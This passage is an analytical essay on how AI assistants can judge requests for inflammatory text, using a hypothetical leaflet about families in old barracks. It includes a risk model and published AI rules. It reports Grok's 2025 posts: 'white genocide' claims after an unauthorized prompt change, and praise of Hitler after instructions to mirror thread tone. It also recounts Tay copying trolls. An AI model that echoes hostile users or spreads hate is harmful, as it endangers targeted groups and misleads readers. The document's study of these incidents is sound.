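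However, more text doesn't guarantee more readers. Someone with no followers can publish a thousand posts that nobody sees. The man can reach his neighbours because he belongs to their group, which has nothing to do with the assistant. The assistant's help matters most to someone who already has an audience but lacks the time or skill to write.

Other people may then spread the message further. The Project suggests that frightening messages may spread more widely and quickly than purely hateful ones, because many of the people who share them feel real fear and mean no harm. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate Workbook* (2016) advises people planning campaigns against hateful speech to consider whether a medium will prompt the audience to spread their message. The same question is useful for a hostile message. A paper leaflet usually stays in the house where it was delivered,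 while a recipient can forward a WhatsApp message to another group with two taps.

### Repetition, trust and other sources

Repetition tends to make people more willing to accept an idea, which is another reason ten posts can do more harm than one. Repetition can also happen inside the chat, if the man comes back every evening to ask about the families and the assistant keeps using his phrase "the barracks problem". No single reply would look alarming, and an assistant without memory would have no record of using the phrase the night before.

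People are more likely to believe a message when they trust the medium that carries it. In the chat, the medium is the assistant, which the man may trust a great deal. His neighbours may trust the parish newsletter. If he asks the assistant to write an article for the newsletter, it should be especially careful about factual claims, because readers will assume somebody has checked them.

The museum's workbook also asks whether a medium is one-way or allows a conversation. A leaflet through the letterbox is one-way, so a neighbour who knows its story is false can't correct it for the other households. In a neighbourhood group, she can reply underneath. A private chat is also two-way, but the only people who could contradict the assistant's account of the barracks are the user and whoever he shows it to.

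The Project adds that messages persuade more easily when the audience has no other source of news, or none it believes. Its example is Myanmar, where most people had relied on government-controlled media for decades. Only 1.1% of the population had internet access in 2012, when the country emerged from military rule. Within four years, half the population had a mobile phone, and most of them had free access to Facebook, which many came to regard as the whole internet. Facebook then became a highly influential medium for false and frightening messages about the Rohingya. An administrator of a village that had banned Muslims from staying overnight told *The New York Times* that he was grateful to Facebook for "the true information".

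Some users may come to depend on an assistant in a similar way. Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025) quotes Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a free-speech researcher at Vanderbilt University, who expects more and more people to get information through chatbots. In the same article, Jonathan Hall, the British official who reviews terrorism legislation, worries that people receive a chatbot's advice in their bedrooms, where nobody else can disagree with it. He thinks this can produce conspiracy theories or a deep distrust of democracy, and can lay the groundwork for violence even when nobody intends it.

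The comparison with Myanmar is limited because Facebook carried posts from officials, monks and anonymous accounts who wanted to frighten people, while an assistant composes its own answer and can correct a rumour. A user who trusts it above all other sources may therefore be better informed than his neighbours. GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, weakened conspiracy beliefs in the experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. But the same trust would make a mistake more harmful. If the man asks whether the families have criminal records, the assistant should tell him what it doesn't know and where he could check, such as the council or the local police. It can do this without knowing how much he relies on it.

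### Language

The Project treats the language of a message as part of its medium. After the violence in Kenya, more than one Kenyan independently told Benesch that they heard a message in English or Kiswahili with their heads, but the same message in their mother tongue with their hearts. This evidence is anecdotal, though many bilingual people would recognize the feeling.

An assistant can translate a leaflet immediately. Even if all the readers understand the national language, a version in their mother tongue might move them more. It also excludes anyone who doesn't speak that language, which may include the people the leaflet attacks, who could otherwise object. Most requests for a mother-tongue version have no such purpose. Health workers and candidates ask for one because people listen to it. The language is worth noticing only when the text is already inflammatory. An assistant may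 also write fluently in a language but be poor at recognizing its slurs and code words.

### Signs of intended distribution

The format of a request is often the best evidence of where the text will go. Suppose the man had asked for something other than a leaflet:

| Request | Likely readers | What the format suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A diary entry about how the barracks frighten him | The man himself | No distribution, although he could post the entry later |
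| A seminar handout on propaganda against migrants | A class | A teacher to explain the examples, and students who can argue |
| A one-page leaflet | Households near the barracks | Wide local reach, with no way for readers to answer publicly |
| Ten posts for a neighbourhood group | Neighbours who know one another | Repetition in a place readers trust, though others can reply |

Smaller details can settle doubtful cases. A character limit, a row of hashtags or the line "share before they delete this" means the user is thinking about circulation. A request to address readers by street name suggests that he plans to put the text through letterboxes. If he wants each of the ten posts to sound like a different resident, he probably intends to make a single opinion look widely shared.

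Most people who ask for ten posts want an audience for something ordinary, such as selling candles or saving a bus route. The number of posts matters when they accuse a whole group. Attributing the posts to invented residents is a separate problem, because it misleads the neighbours about how many people share the man's fear. An assistant could reasonably write one post for him to publish under his own name, but not the other nine.

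These signs are easy to hide. The man can ask for a diary entry and post it an hour later, or request one post in each of ten separate conversations. An assistant would gain little by suspecting every private format, because it would distrust many real diaries to catch a few leaflets. Checking whether the text would work in public as it stands is more useful. A diary entry that reads "I lay awake again listening for the gate" would make a poor leaflet, but one that addresses "everyone on Mill Street" and lists what the families are planning would work as a leaflet without changes.

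### When the assistant can post

Some assistants can send email or post from a user's accounts. Suppose the man connects his assistant to the neighbourhood group and asks it to post something about the barracks every evening until the march.

The assistant now knows much more than it did when it was only drafting, so many of the usual excuses for uncertainty no longer apply. It knows the medium, and it may be able to see that the group has 900 members and read what they wrote last night. If several of them are discussing petrol, it has direct evidence of a susceptible audience.

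When the man receives a draft, he has to read it, copy it and decide to publish it, and he may think better of it at any of these points. An assistant with permission to post removes these chances to catch a mistake. It can delete a post later, but people may already have read it or taken a screenshot.

Showing the user each post before it goes out would restore one of the pauses. He could catch a post where the assistant misunderstood him, but the check won't protect the neighbours if he wants exactly what it wrote. So the assistant has to judge each post as a publication, including the fifth, when the earlier four have changed the mood of the group.

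An assistant that reads a group's messages and tries to fit in may also adopt the tone of whoever is angriest. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said something similar had happened to Grok.

### Grok on X

Users of X can ask Grok a question in a public thread. Its answer appears there for everyone to read, so no second speaker has to pass it on.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of someone who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. xAI wrote in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that guide its replies, at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time.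 The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

These replies were worrying more because of the medium than the wording. Many were fairly restrained. Grok called the genocide claim "highly debated" in the baseball reply, and VentureBeat found some of the answers nuanced. In a private chat about South Africa, they might have passed without comment. On X, Grok repeatedly posted the same claim about one group threatening another in reply to people who had asked about something else.

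The posts in July were much worse. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind "anti-white hate". According to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), some of its statements endorsed violence against Jews, and it repeated a dehumanizing neo-Nazi trope about Jews more than 100 times in an hour, a rate that a leaflet writer would struggle to match alone.

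xAI's explanation appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). An update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally reactivated old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. By removing instructions one at a time and running other tests, the company traced the behaviour to a few lines. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok gave more weight to earlier posts in a thread than to responding responsibly, and reinforced any hate speech it found there.

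In August the company's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, told members of Congress that this was "a bug, plain and simple". Jewish Insider, which obtained her letter, reports that she said the underlying model was unaffected and the fault was confined to the bot's "integration layer on X". The lawmakers had already asked why, if Grok produces Nazi ideology once certain filters are gone, people shouldn't conclude that the ideology was in its training all along.

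Both sides may be partly right. The update explains why the posts began that night. But none of the lines xAI quoted mentions Jews or Hitler, so that content must have come from either the posts Grok was answering or its training. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without any prompting from users, which suggests that those came from training. Grok also posted that Musk's recent changes had "dialed down the woke filters", but a chatbot's account of its own programming is poor evidence.

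Microsoft had a similar problem years earlier, when its chatbot Tay began praising Hitler after a day of talking to trolls and others on Twitter, as Jackson and Berger recount in a research note for the Middlebury Institute. A bot that copies its users is risky in any medium, but on a public network the worst users can choose what everyone else reads.

The public setting also helped to stop it. X users and the Anti-Defamation League complained, and xAI removed posts and suspended Grok's replies the same day. If Grok had sent the same answers in a thousand private chats, most recipients might have ignored them or agreed with them, and told nobody. Mistakes in private outputs may therefore last longer, even though each output reaches fewer people than a post.

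### How governments responded

*Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm Over Grok* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2025) announced a letter to Musk on 11 July. Hickenlooper and other American politicians from both parties followed with a letter on 21 July. They asked what tests xAI ran before an update, whether any of them measured the risk of Grok promoting violence against Jews, and whether the tests before the May and July updates had shown warning signs.

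Euronews' *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments* (2025) includes among the July posts Grok's remark that it was "sceptical" about the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The lawmakers' letter dates the remark to May and cites both the post and xAI's explanation, so May is more likely.

Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission on 9 July to open an investigation, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. He relied on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission called xAI's representatives to a meeting the following week. In September it asked X for information about Grok's antisemitic posts, the Cypriot outlet Sigmalive reports in *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*, and in November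 its spokesman called Grok's output "appalling".

The formal investigation did not open until 26 January 2026, and it was mainly about a different scandal. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) cites manipulated sexual images as its example of illegal content and doesn't mention the posts about Hitler, although the Commission's spokesman did refer to antisemitic content when he announced the case. The investigation is examining whether X properly assessed the risks of building Grok into its platform. Regulators are thus looking at the combination of a chatbot and a public network, which is also where xAI located its fault. In December, Vergnolle (2026) still described the investigation as a test of the law in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*.

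A Turkish court acted much faster, banning Grok posts that insulted Islam and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The Times of Israel's *EU says taking Musk's AI chatbot's antisemitism extremely seriously* mentions the ban in passing. Insulting a president isn't dangerous speech, and the Project's guide warns that governments often use laws against hateful speech to punish dissenters.

### How far generated text has travelled

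The Grok posts are clear evidence that a chatbot can publish inflammatory text about a group very quickly, but not that the text led to violence. Hickenlooper and his colleagues did not connect the posts to any attack, though they had good reason to mention one.

The volume of content can grow quickly when creating and publishing it are the same step. Vergnolle reports that in late 2025 and early 2026, Grok generated at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children that then circulated on X. These images harmed the children in them directly, so they don't show how far a text would spread or whether it would persuade anyone.

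There is much less evidence about text that a user requests in private and then distributes. Jackson and Berger, writing some time after November 2023, noted that generative AI had already contributed to misinformation about the war in Gaza, but not on a large scale. They expected the volume and quality of AI-generated hoaxes to increase dramatically, but conceded that these fears might prove overblown. At about the same time, Tech Against Terrorism had found little systematic use of generative AI by extremists. These are early assessments of much weaker models, and they include no data on how many people read such texts in 2025 or 2026.

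Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports about accounts they have banned, including accounts that produced political propaganda. These reports cover only the cases a company detected. Large campaigns are easier to detect because they use many accounts and leave posts that investigators can trace. A man who asks for one leaflet and delivers it on foot will probably never appear in a threat report. Neither a low number of detected cases nor a striking case can therefore show how often private drafts reach the public.

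What a report counts also matters, because a campaign may produce thousands of posts that only its own fake accounts like and share. Even twenty readers could be enough to hurt somebody if they all lived beside the barracks. An analyst would want to know how many real people read the text, whether they belonged to a susceptible audience, and whether the AI version reached more of them than the author could have managed alone. The last of these is the hardest to establish, because the analyst can't see the leaflet the author would have written without the AI.

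### Is a private draft a private thought?

Many people use an assistant as they would a notebook, writing out an angry argument to see whether they believe it and then closing the window. A test designed for radio broadcasts seems poorly suited to this private use, and few people would want a writing tool that refused to write a hateful sentence. Index on Censorship quotes the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre on how much freedom of thought depends on finding unfiltered information. Calvet-Bademunt argues that heavy restrictions harm the range of views a person can encounter, even if the text is "just generated by me asking a question".

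Unlike a pen or word processor, which records what the user already wants to say, an assistant contributes to the message by supplying arguments the user hadn't thought of, in better prose than the user could write. If the assistant declines to write a leaflet, the user can still think what they like and write it themselves.

How much the assistant contributes varies. Hall argues that a chatbot's text depends "almost decisively" on the user's prompts, so it is hard to see how an engineer could be liable for it. Tanya Goodin, who runs an ethics consultancy, responds in the same article that companies design the chatbot and choose its training data, so they have to take responsibility. They are arguing about blame, but Hall's observation about prompts is useful here too. If the man pastes in his own diary entry and asks for the spelling to be corrected, he wrote nearly all of the result, whereas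 the assistant wrote most of it if he types one line about the barracks and receives three hundred words accusing the families of planning an attack.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because people have always thought with help from books and friends. A friend may talk through someone's worst suspicions for an hour and still refuse to write his leaflet, and most people would consider both decent. An assistant can do the same. It should discuss the case against the families, explain what their opponents believe, and help the man write in his diary that he is afraid of them or even hates them. It can do all this without giving him a ready-made accusation that would persuade his neighbours.

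Privacy is therefore a good reason to give users much more room than a broadcaster would get, especially when the text has no obvious second reader. It isn't a complete exemption, because the user is also an audience, as Chail was in his private conversations with his chatbot.

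## Deciding when purpose and readers are unknown

The man who wants a leaflet about the families in the old barracks may hope that somebody will attack them, or he may only want the council to call a meeting. His request could be the same either way. How much this uncertainty matters depends partly on whether speech must be ill-intentioned to be dangerous. The Dangerous Speech Project and the United Nations have taken different views on this.

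### Two views of intent

The Project's definition doesn't require intent. The UN's approach comes from the Rabat Plan of Action, which a group of experts adopted in Morocco in October 2012, and which appears in full in OHCHR's *Informe de la Alta Comisionada de las Naciones Unidas* (2013), a report by the UN's human rights office. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The plan proposes a six-part test for deciding when such speech is a crime:

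1. Context: what was the social and political situation when the speaker made and spread the statement?
2. Speaker: what standing did the speaker have with the audience?
3. Intent: did the speaker mean to incite people? Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
4. Content and form: how provocative and direct was the statement, and what kind of argument did it make?
5. Extent: how public was it, how often did the speaker repeat it, how many people did it reach, and could they act on it?
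6. Likelihood: was there a reasonable probability that it would lead to action against the group?

A statement has to meet all six parts to count as a crime. Most of these parts resemble the Project's five factors, but none of the five corresponds to intent.

The experts included intent because the Covenant refers to "advocacy" and "incitement", not to merely distributing material. Media Defence, which gives journalists legal help, cites *Jersild v Denmark* as a prime example of the difference. Danish courts had convicted a television journalist after he broadcast an interview in which young men made racist remarks, and in 1994 the European Court of Human Rights held that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. The experts also worried that governments were using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities while leaving real incitement unpunished, so they wanted a high threshold,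 with criminal penalties as a last resort.

The Project aims to predict and prevent violence, not to punish speakers. Benesch argues that it is often hard to know what someone was thinking, especially online. A definition that required intent would also exclude a false rumour passed on by a frightened parent, even if the rumour gets someone killed.

A court should have to establish what a speaker meant before convicting him, because he may go to prison. An assistant that leaves an accusation out of a leaflet does the user much less harm, so it doesn't need proof that the user is malicious. If it did require bad intent, it would have to write an inflammatory leaflet for anyone who sincerely believed the leaflet's claims.

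Intent is still useful evidence. A user who says he wants the families driven out is more likely to distribute the leaflet, and to choose readers who might act on it. But evidence of intent is usually scarce. The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech*, which builds on the Rabat test, says that intent can be extremely hard to determine. It suggests looking at how the speaker has treated the group, which audience he chose and how he reacted afterwards. An assistant rarely knows about a user's past, and the user can't have reacted to the effects of a leaflet that nobody has read. Of the three, the assistant can usually consider only the audience the user says he has in mind.

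The Rabat plan's limits on restricting speech suit assistants better than its intent requirement does. According to OHCHR, a restriction must be the least intrusive measure available, and its benefit must outweigh the harm to free expression. By that standard, an assistant shouldn't refuse a whole leaflet when it could leave out one accusation instead.

### Choosing a reply for everyone who might ask

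If two people send an assistant the same words and it knows nothing else about them, it has no basis for helping one and refusing the other. So when it decides whether to help the man with the leaflet, it is also deciding for everyone else who might send the same request.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* applies this idea by telling Claude to imagine that 1,000 different users have sent the same message, and to look for the best way of responding to all of them. Anthropic describes the resulting decisions as more like policies than individual choices. The company published the document in January 2026 and uses it directly in training, as Azar reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026).

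If 1,000 users asked Claude which common household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas, some might want to hurt somebody, but most would probably be curious or worried about safety. The information is also easy to find, so Claude can explain which chemicals to keep apart and why. Claude should be more hesitant if a user asks for step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, because that is more clearly a request for something harmful.

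Whether an assistant should help depends on the possible harm and benefit as well as the proportion of malicious users. Anthropic says some tasks are so risky that Claude should decline them even if only one user in a million could use them to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most people requesting them mean harm, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to other users is large. Thinking about policies also helps when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, such as by asking for ten posts about the barracks in ten separate conversations.

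Anthropic lists eight considerations that affect how much weight a possible harm should get:

- how likely the action is to cause harm at all
- how much difference Claude's help makes, for example when the information is freely available
- how severe the harm would be, and whether anyone could reverse it
- how many people it would affect
- whether Claude would cause the harm directly or help a person who then caused it
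- whether there was consent, as when users risk harming only themselves
- how far Claude would be responsible, for example if somebody had deceived it
- how vulnerable the people involved are

Likelihood, difference, severity, breadth and vulnerability all help to estimate how much harm the leaflet could do. Consent gives no reason to be lenient, since the families haven't agreed to any risk. Direct causation and responsibility mostly concern blame. Both would make the leaflet seem less serious, because the neighbours would decide for themselves whether to attack and the man might have lied about his purpose. Taking blame into account is a reasonable way to judge an assistant's conduct, but it doesn't make the families safer.

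Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe, because refusing can deprive people of useful information or leave legitimate work undone. It adds that Claude needn't act as if it were the last line of defence, because Anthropic and the operators have their own safeguards. This is more reassuring for an account, which the company can monitor and ban, than for a paper leaflet, because nobody moderates what is delivered to people's homes.

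A commentary from the University of Oxford argues that the constitution needs strong human rights safeguards. The Rabat plan's rule about the least intrusive measure would be a good one, since it would require an assistant to justify refusing when a smaller change would be enough.

### A simple model of added risk

The many-users exercise doesn't explain how to combine the different kinds of user. A simple formula can make this clearer:

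> Added risk of a response = the sum, over all kinds of user, of (share of users) × (chance of distribution to a susceptible audience) × (increase in risk caused by this text)

The share of users is the proportion of people sending the request who are of a particular kind, such as novelists or agitators. This share depends on the details of the request. For example, a message with three chapters of a novel attached probably comes from a different mix of people than one without them.

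The chance of distribution is the probability that that kind of user will show the text to people who are ready to accept it. The format of the request gives some evidence of this chance. Platforms can sometimes lower it directly. After the mob killings in India, for example, WhatsApp limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time. An assistant that only drafts text cannot restrict how users share it.

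The increase in risk is the difference between the risk from the assistant's text and the risk from whatever the user would have distributed without it. An assistant that writes a leaflet for a skilled agitator adds little risk, however hostile he is, if he could have written an equally good one himself. It may add more by writing one for a frightened man who would otherwise have written two clumsy sentences.

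In deciding whether to write the text, the assistant also has to consider the value lost by refusing. This is the benefit each kind of user would have received, multiplied by that kind's share of users and added up. Comparing this loss with the added risk requires a common unit. The example below measures benefits in hours of useful work and counts one deadly attack as a loss of 1,000,000 hours, roughly the waking time of four people who would each have lived another 43 years. Anyone who finds this figure too low can substitute a higher one.

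### Three requests from 1,000 users

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the method. Suppose 1,000 people send each of three requests: to analyse a historical speech, to write a villain's speech for a novel, and to write ten posts warning a village that its neighbours will attack.

| Request | Kind of user | Number of users | Chance of distribution to a susceptible audience | Increase in the chance of an attack | Expected loss |
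|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse a speech | Students, teachers and curious readers | 990 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10 hours |
| Analyse a speech | People learning to write propaganda | 10 | 20% | 1 in 100,000 | 20 hours |
| Villain's speech | Writers | 980 | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 98 hours |
| Villain's speech | People using a novel as cover | 20 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 hours |
| Ten village posts | People who believe a false rumour | 900 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 720,000 hours |
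| Ten village posts | People facing a real threat | 50 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 hours |
| Ten village posts | People hoping for an attack | 50 | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 40,000 hours |

We can check the row for people using a novel as cover. Half of the 20 distribute the speech, and each of those ten adds a one-in-10,000 chance of an attack. Together they add 0.001 expected attacks, which is equivalent to a loss of 1,000 hours.

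Suppose the analysis and the villain's speech each save an honest user three hours of work. The analysis is worth 2,970 hours in total and the villain's speech 2,940. The village posts could be far more valuable, because some of the people asking are in danger. If a warning from one of those 50 users has one chance in 500 of preventing a deadly attack, the posts are worth 100,000 hours.

The assistant can also write a safer version of each text. It could analyse the speech without quoting it, and write a scene in which listeners keep interrupting the villain. It could replace the ten posts with a notice that accuses nobody and tells people what a named witness saw, where to find safety and how to reach the police. We assume each safer version keeps nine-tenths of the original's value and carries a tenth of its risk.

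The increase in risk is the least certain number, because nobody knows how much one text adds to the chance of an attack. The next table shows the net benefit in hours if that number is right, ten times too high or ten times too low, with declining scored as zero in each case.

| Response | Increase is a tenth of the assumed figure | Increase is as assumed | Increase is ten times the assumed figure |
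|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis, as asked | 2,967 | 2,940 | 2,671 |
| Analysis, without quotations | 2,673 | 2,670 | 2,643 |
| Villain's speech, as asked | 2,830 | 1,842 | −8,040 |
| Villain's speech, as an interrupted scene | 2,635 | 2,536 | 1,548 |
| Ten village posts, as asked | 20,000 | −700,000 | −7,900,000 |
| A notice that accuses nobody | 82,000 | 10,000 | −710,000 |

The assistant should write the analysis as asked in all three columns. The actual case for writing it may be even stronger, because the Dangerous Speech Project lists teaching people to recognize dangerous speech, which it calls "inoculation", as one way to prevent violence.

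For the villain's speech, a free-standing version is best if the increase in risk is very small, and an interrupted scene is best otherwise. Declining is never best. An assistant that can't tell which risk estimate is right should write the scene, because that gives up 195 hours if the low estimate is right but avoids losing thousands if the high one is.

The assistant should never write the ten posts as asked. The notice does better at the low and middle figures, but at the high figure even a careful warning causes more harm than it prevents. In that case, the assistant should write nothing for circulation, though it can still help the user get to safety and contact the police.

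This last decision doesn't depend on how much harm an attack is assumed to do. At the middle figure, the posts add 0.8 attacks and prevent 0.1, so writing them as asked is a mistake whether an attack is counted as a loss of a million hours or a billion.

The people hoping for an attack account for 5% of the added risk from the posts. An assistant that identified and refused them all would leave the other 95% in place, most of it from users who believe the rumour. This result depends on the invented figure of 900, but it fits the Project's view that many people share frightening messages without meaning harm. A court would probably find that no single user's posts met the Rabat test for likelihood, since each set adds at most one chance in 1,000 of an attack.

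The model counts attacks but not people who come to condone them, although the Project's definition covers both. It also treats each user's text as separate, which leaves out the effect of repetition. Benesch points out that people who hear a claim often enough may conclude that everyone around them accepts it, and then go along with it even if they don't believe it themselves. A hundred sets of posts in one district could therefore do much more harm than the same posts scattered across a hundred countries.

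### Comparing the possible responses

An assistant can do more than comply or refuse, and it can combine several responses in one reply.

| Response | Effect on risk or value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Write the text as asked | Keeps all the value and all the added risk | Suitable only when the added risk is small |
| Keep the argument without the hallmarks | Lowers the increase in risk | Doesn't work when the accusation is the whole argument |
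| Add framing, such as a note that the text is propaganda | Lowers the increase in risk while the note stays attached | The user can delete it |
| Check the factual claim | Lowers the chance of distribution if the user changes his mind | The assistant often can't verify a prediction of an attack |
| Ask about the purpose | Helps to separate different kinds of user | Users can lie |
| Offer counterspeech | May make the user or later readers doubt the claim | The user may not want it |
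| Decline | Removes the assistant's contribution to the risk | Loses all the value, and the user may get a similar text elsewhere |

For the man with the leaflet, the assistant could first ask what has happened and correct anything it knows to be false. It could then write a leaflet that criticizes the council's silence and calls for a public meeting, but leaves out any claim that the families are planning something. It should tell him what it left out and why. This leaflet would meet most of a worried resident's needs but be of little use to an agitator.

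Checking the claim may do more good than looking for bad intentions. In the village example, 900 people believed the false rumour. If a correction persuaded a third of them not to post, the expected loss would fall by 240,000 hours, compared with 40,000 hours if everyone who hoped for an attack were stopped.

A refusal prevents very little if another chatbot would write the same posts a minute later. The arithmetic above already allows for this. An assistant shouldn't rely heavily on this argument, though, because every other assistant could use it too, and then all of them would write the posts.

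### Do disclaimers survive copying?

A disclaimer may be lost when the text is shared, so relying on one is risky, though it is an attractive compromise because the user still gets his text. The best-known evidence of this risk is the Pakistani charity's film, which lost every sign of its purpose before it spread as a rumour.

That is one case, and people know about it because it went so badly. A search found no study measuring how often written disclaimers are kept when text is copied. But an agitator can remove a disclaimer as easily as he can cut the notes from an annotated leaflet, and even an honest user will probably delete a note the assistant addressed to them.

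The users who pose the least risk are therefore the most likely to keep a disclaimer. In the villain example, if every real novelist kept a note saying that the speech was fiction, and everyone using the novel as cover removed it, the note could prevent at most 98 of the 1,098 hours of expected loss.

Framing works better when removing it requires rewriting the text, as with the interrupted scene. A factual notice can do something similar by putting the source and the limits of the claim in the same sentence: "Police have confirmed one theft on Mill Street and have not named a suspect." Someone could still change this sentence, but they would have to invent a new claim, not just delete a caveat.

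Presenting hostile text in a respectable form can also make it more convincing. The Council of Europe toolkit describes racism disguised as academic discourse, in which the speaker cites obscure or discredited theories. If an assistant had written a one-sided attack on the barracks families under the heading "Discussion paper", the heading would have made the attack look more authoritative without making it any safer.

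### Does counterspeech work?

Counterspeech could mean replying to the user's own claims or helping him write something that calms his neighbours. Most of the evidence concerns public replies on social media. *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, by Benesch, Ruths and colleagues, draws on a Twitter study they conducted between 2014 and 2016. They counted a reply as successful if the person who posted the hateful message apologized for it, recanted it or deleted it, or if the exchange improved how other people discussed the subject.

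Researchers found many cases where replying to hateful posts worked. On Martin Luther King Day, one user posted racial slurs while another kept replying kindly, and the first eventually apologized. At the University of Illinois, students posted racist and misogynist abuse about their chancellor because she hadn't cancelled classes on a very cold day. Former students warned them that employers could see the posts, and many deleted them.

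The study was qualitative and didn't establish how often counterspeech works. Benesch and colleagues also didn't know whether people who deleted posts behaved differently later. They thought counterspeech was most likely to influence people who weren't deeply committed to hatred, which could describe many users frightened by a rumour.

Some of the methods the researchers recommended would work less well in a private chat. Calling a post racist can shame its author because other people are watching, but a user can close the window if an assistant calls their message racist. Another method is to start from common ground, for example by saying "I am also a conservative, but", which an assistant can't honestly say. It can still use a friendly tone, which the researchers recommended even in reply to hostile messages. They advised against insults, which can make people cling to their views.

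They also found that correcting a speaker's facts usually failed to influence that speaker, because people committed to a conclusion tend to fit new facts into it. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which conversations with GPT-4 Turbo weakened belief in conspiracy theories. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect. But its conversations were private and its participants had agreed to discuss their beliefs, and people may change their minds more easily without an audience.

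Benesch and colleagues suspected that counterspeech's effect on onlookers might matter more than its effect on the original speaker. A private chat has no onlookers, so the assistant can reach them only through what the user distributes. *Counterspeech as Persuasion and Media Effects* (2023) distinguishes four audiences for counterspeech (hate groups, violent extremists, vulnerable people and the general public) and notes that hate speech affects them differently. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum advises choosing speakers who can reach and influence the intended audience.

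The man with the leaflet may be that kind of speaker. If his neighbours trust him, an invitation from him to meet some of the families could do more good than anything an assistant published under its own name. The assistant can offer to draft the invitation, but it shouldn't write it in place of the leaflet without telling him.

### Are the numbers only guesses?

Precise-looking arithmetic can make a prejudice seem like a calculation. Someone who distrusts a religious group could assume that half the people who ask about its teachings are extremists. The method would then produce a refusal because of that assumption. Swapping in another group, as in the consistency test for hallmarks, would help expose the prejudice.

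But an assistant that writes or refuses to write a text is already acting on a guess about who is asking and what they will do. Writing down the guess lets other people challenge it and shows which mistakes would change the decision. In the example, the risk from the historical analysis would have to be about 100 times higher before declining was better than writing it as asked, so there is little point in debating whether the true figure is twice as high. For the villain's speech, a tenfold error is enough to make the free-standing version a bad idea, so evidence about that number would be useful.

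This calculation is more useful for writing an assistant's rules, or for understanding why two similar requests deserve different answers, than for responding to individual messages. Nobody needs to run it for every message, and an assistant that tried would probably produce false precision.

### Why should honest users pay for other people's misuse?

A novelist may reasonably object that she has done nothing wrong and shouldn't get a worse speech because 20 strangers might misuse it. She is right that the worse speech helps her less. In the example, each writer who gets the interrupted scene loses a tenth of the three hours saved, or 18 minutes. She would lose all three hours if the assistant refused.

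The villagers haven't done anything wrong either, and they could lose much more. That justifies small burdens on honest users when the danger is serious, but it doesn't justify refusing out of habit. The difference between 18 minutes and three hours is a good reason to look for a safer version before declining. The assistant should also avoid implying that the novelist is one of the 20. Anthropic recommends this for requests that are nearly always innocent, and says that if Claude does decline, it can acknowledge that this particular user is probably not malicious.

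The objection is stronger when the burden falls on the same people every time. A historian of the Rwandan genocide and an Ahmadi writer who documents threats against his community will both send many requests that resemble requests for propaganda, so even small burdens add up for them. They can sometimes avoid the burden by supplying more of their work, such as the chapter that the passage belongs to, because relatively few people who want propaganda will have a chapter to show. This evidence is weaker than it used to be, since an assistant could write the chapter too.

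### Does asking about purpose invite lies?

Asking "What is this for?" works badly if a particular answer is enough to get the text, since an agitator can claim to be a teacher. Anthropic argues that when someone gives false context to get help, at least part of the responsibility for any harm shifts to that person, though this wouldn't protect the people the text endangers.

Questions are more useful when the answers change what the assistant writes. It might ask the man which incident he means, what the police have said and what he wants his neighbours to do. Honest answers improve the leaflet. If he invents an incident, the assistant can still attribute the account to him and limit the text to that incident, so he gains less by lying than if the assistant had asked only whether he was a teacher.

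Many users who could cause harm have no reason to lie. People who believe that their neighbours will attack tonight will usually say so, because they want help. Even a user with violent intentions may reveal them. In Anthropic's example, Claude should normally explain how to whittle a knife, but not if the user adds that he wants to kill his sister. Claude may then remain wary for the rest of the conversation, even if the user says he was joking.

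Questions also take time, and most requests don't need them. An assistant that demanded a reason before analysing a historical speech would annoy 990 people in the example and learn almost nothing about the other ten. An assistant should ask only when a plausible answer would change its reply.

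## Published rules and how assistants behave

OpenAI (2025) tells its models never to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. The rule appears in the Model Spec, a public document on how the models behind ChatGPT should behave. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should answer without asking whether he intends to build it, because mentioning a bomb is not a sign of wanting to build one. If a user asks for help building the bomb, the model should refuse to help, even with the arithmetic.

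Under this rule, the assistant could still ask the man with the leaflet which incident he means, because the question would help it write the leaflet and isn't meant to test him. OpenAI encourages such clarifying questions. But if he volunteers that he wants the families burned out of the barracks, the assistant should stop helping.

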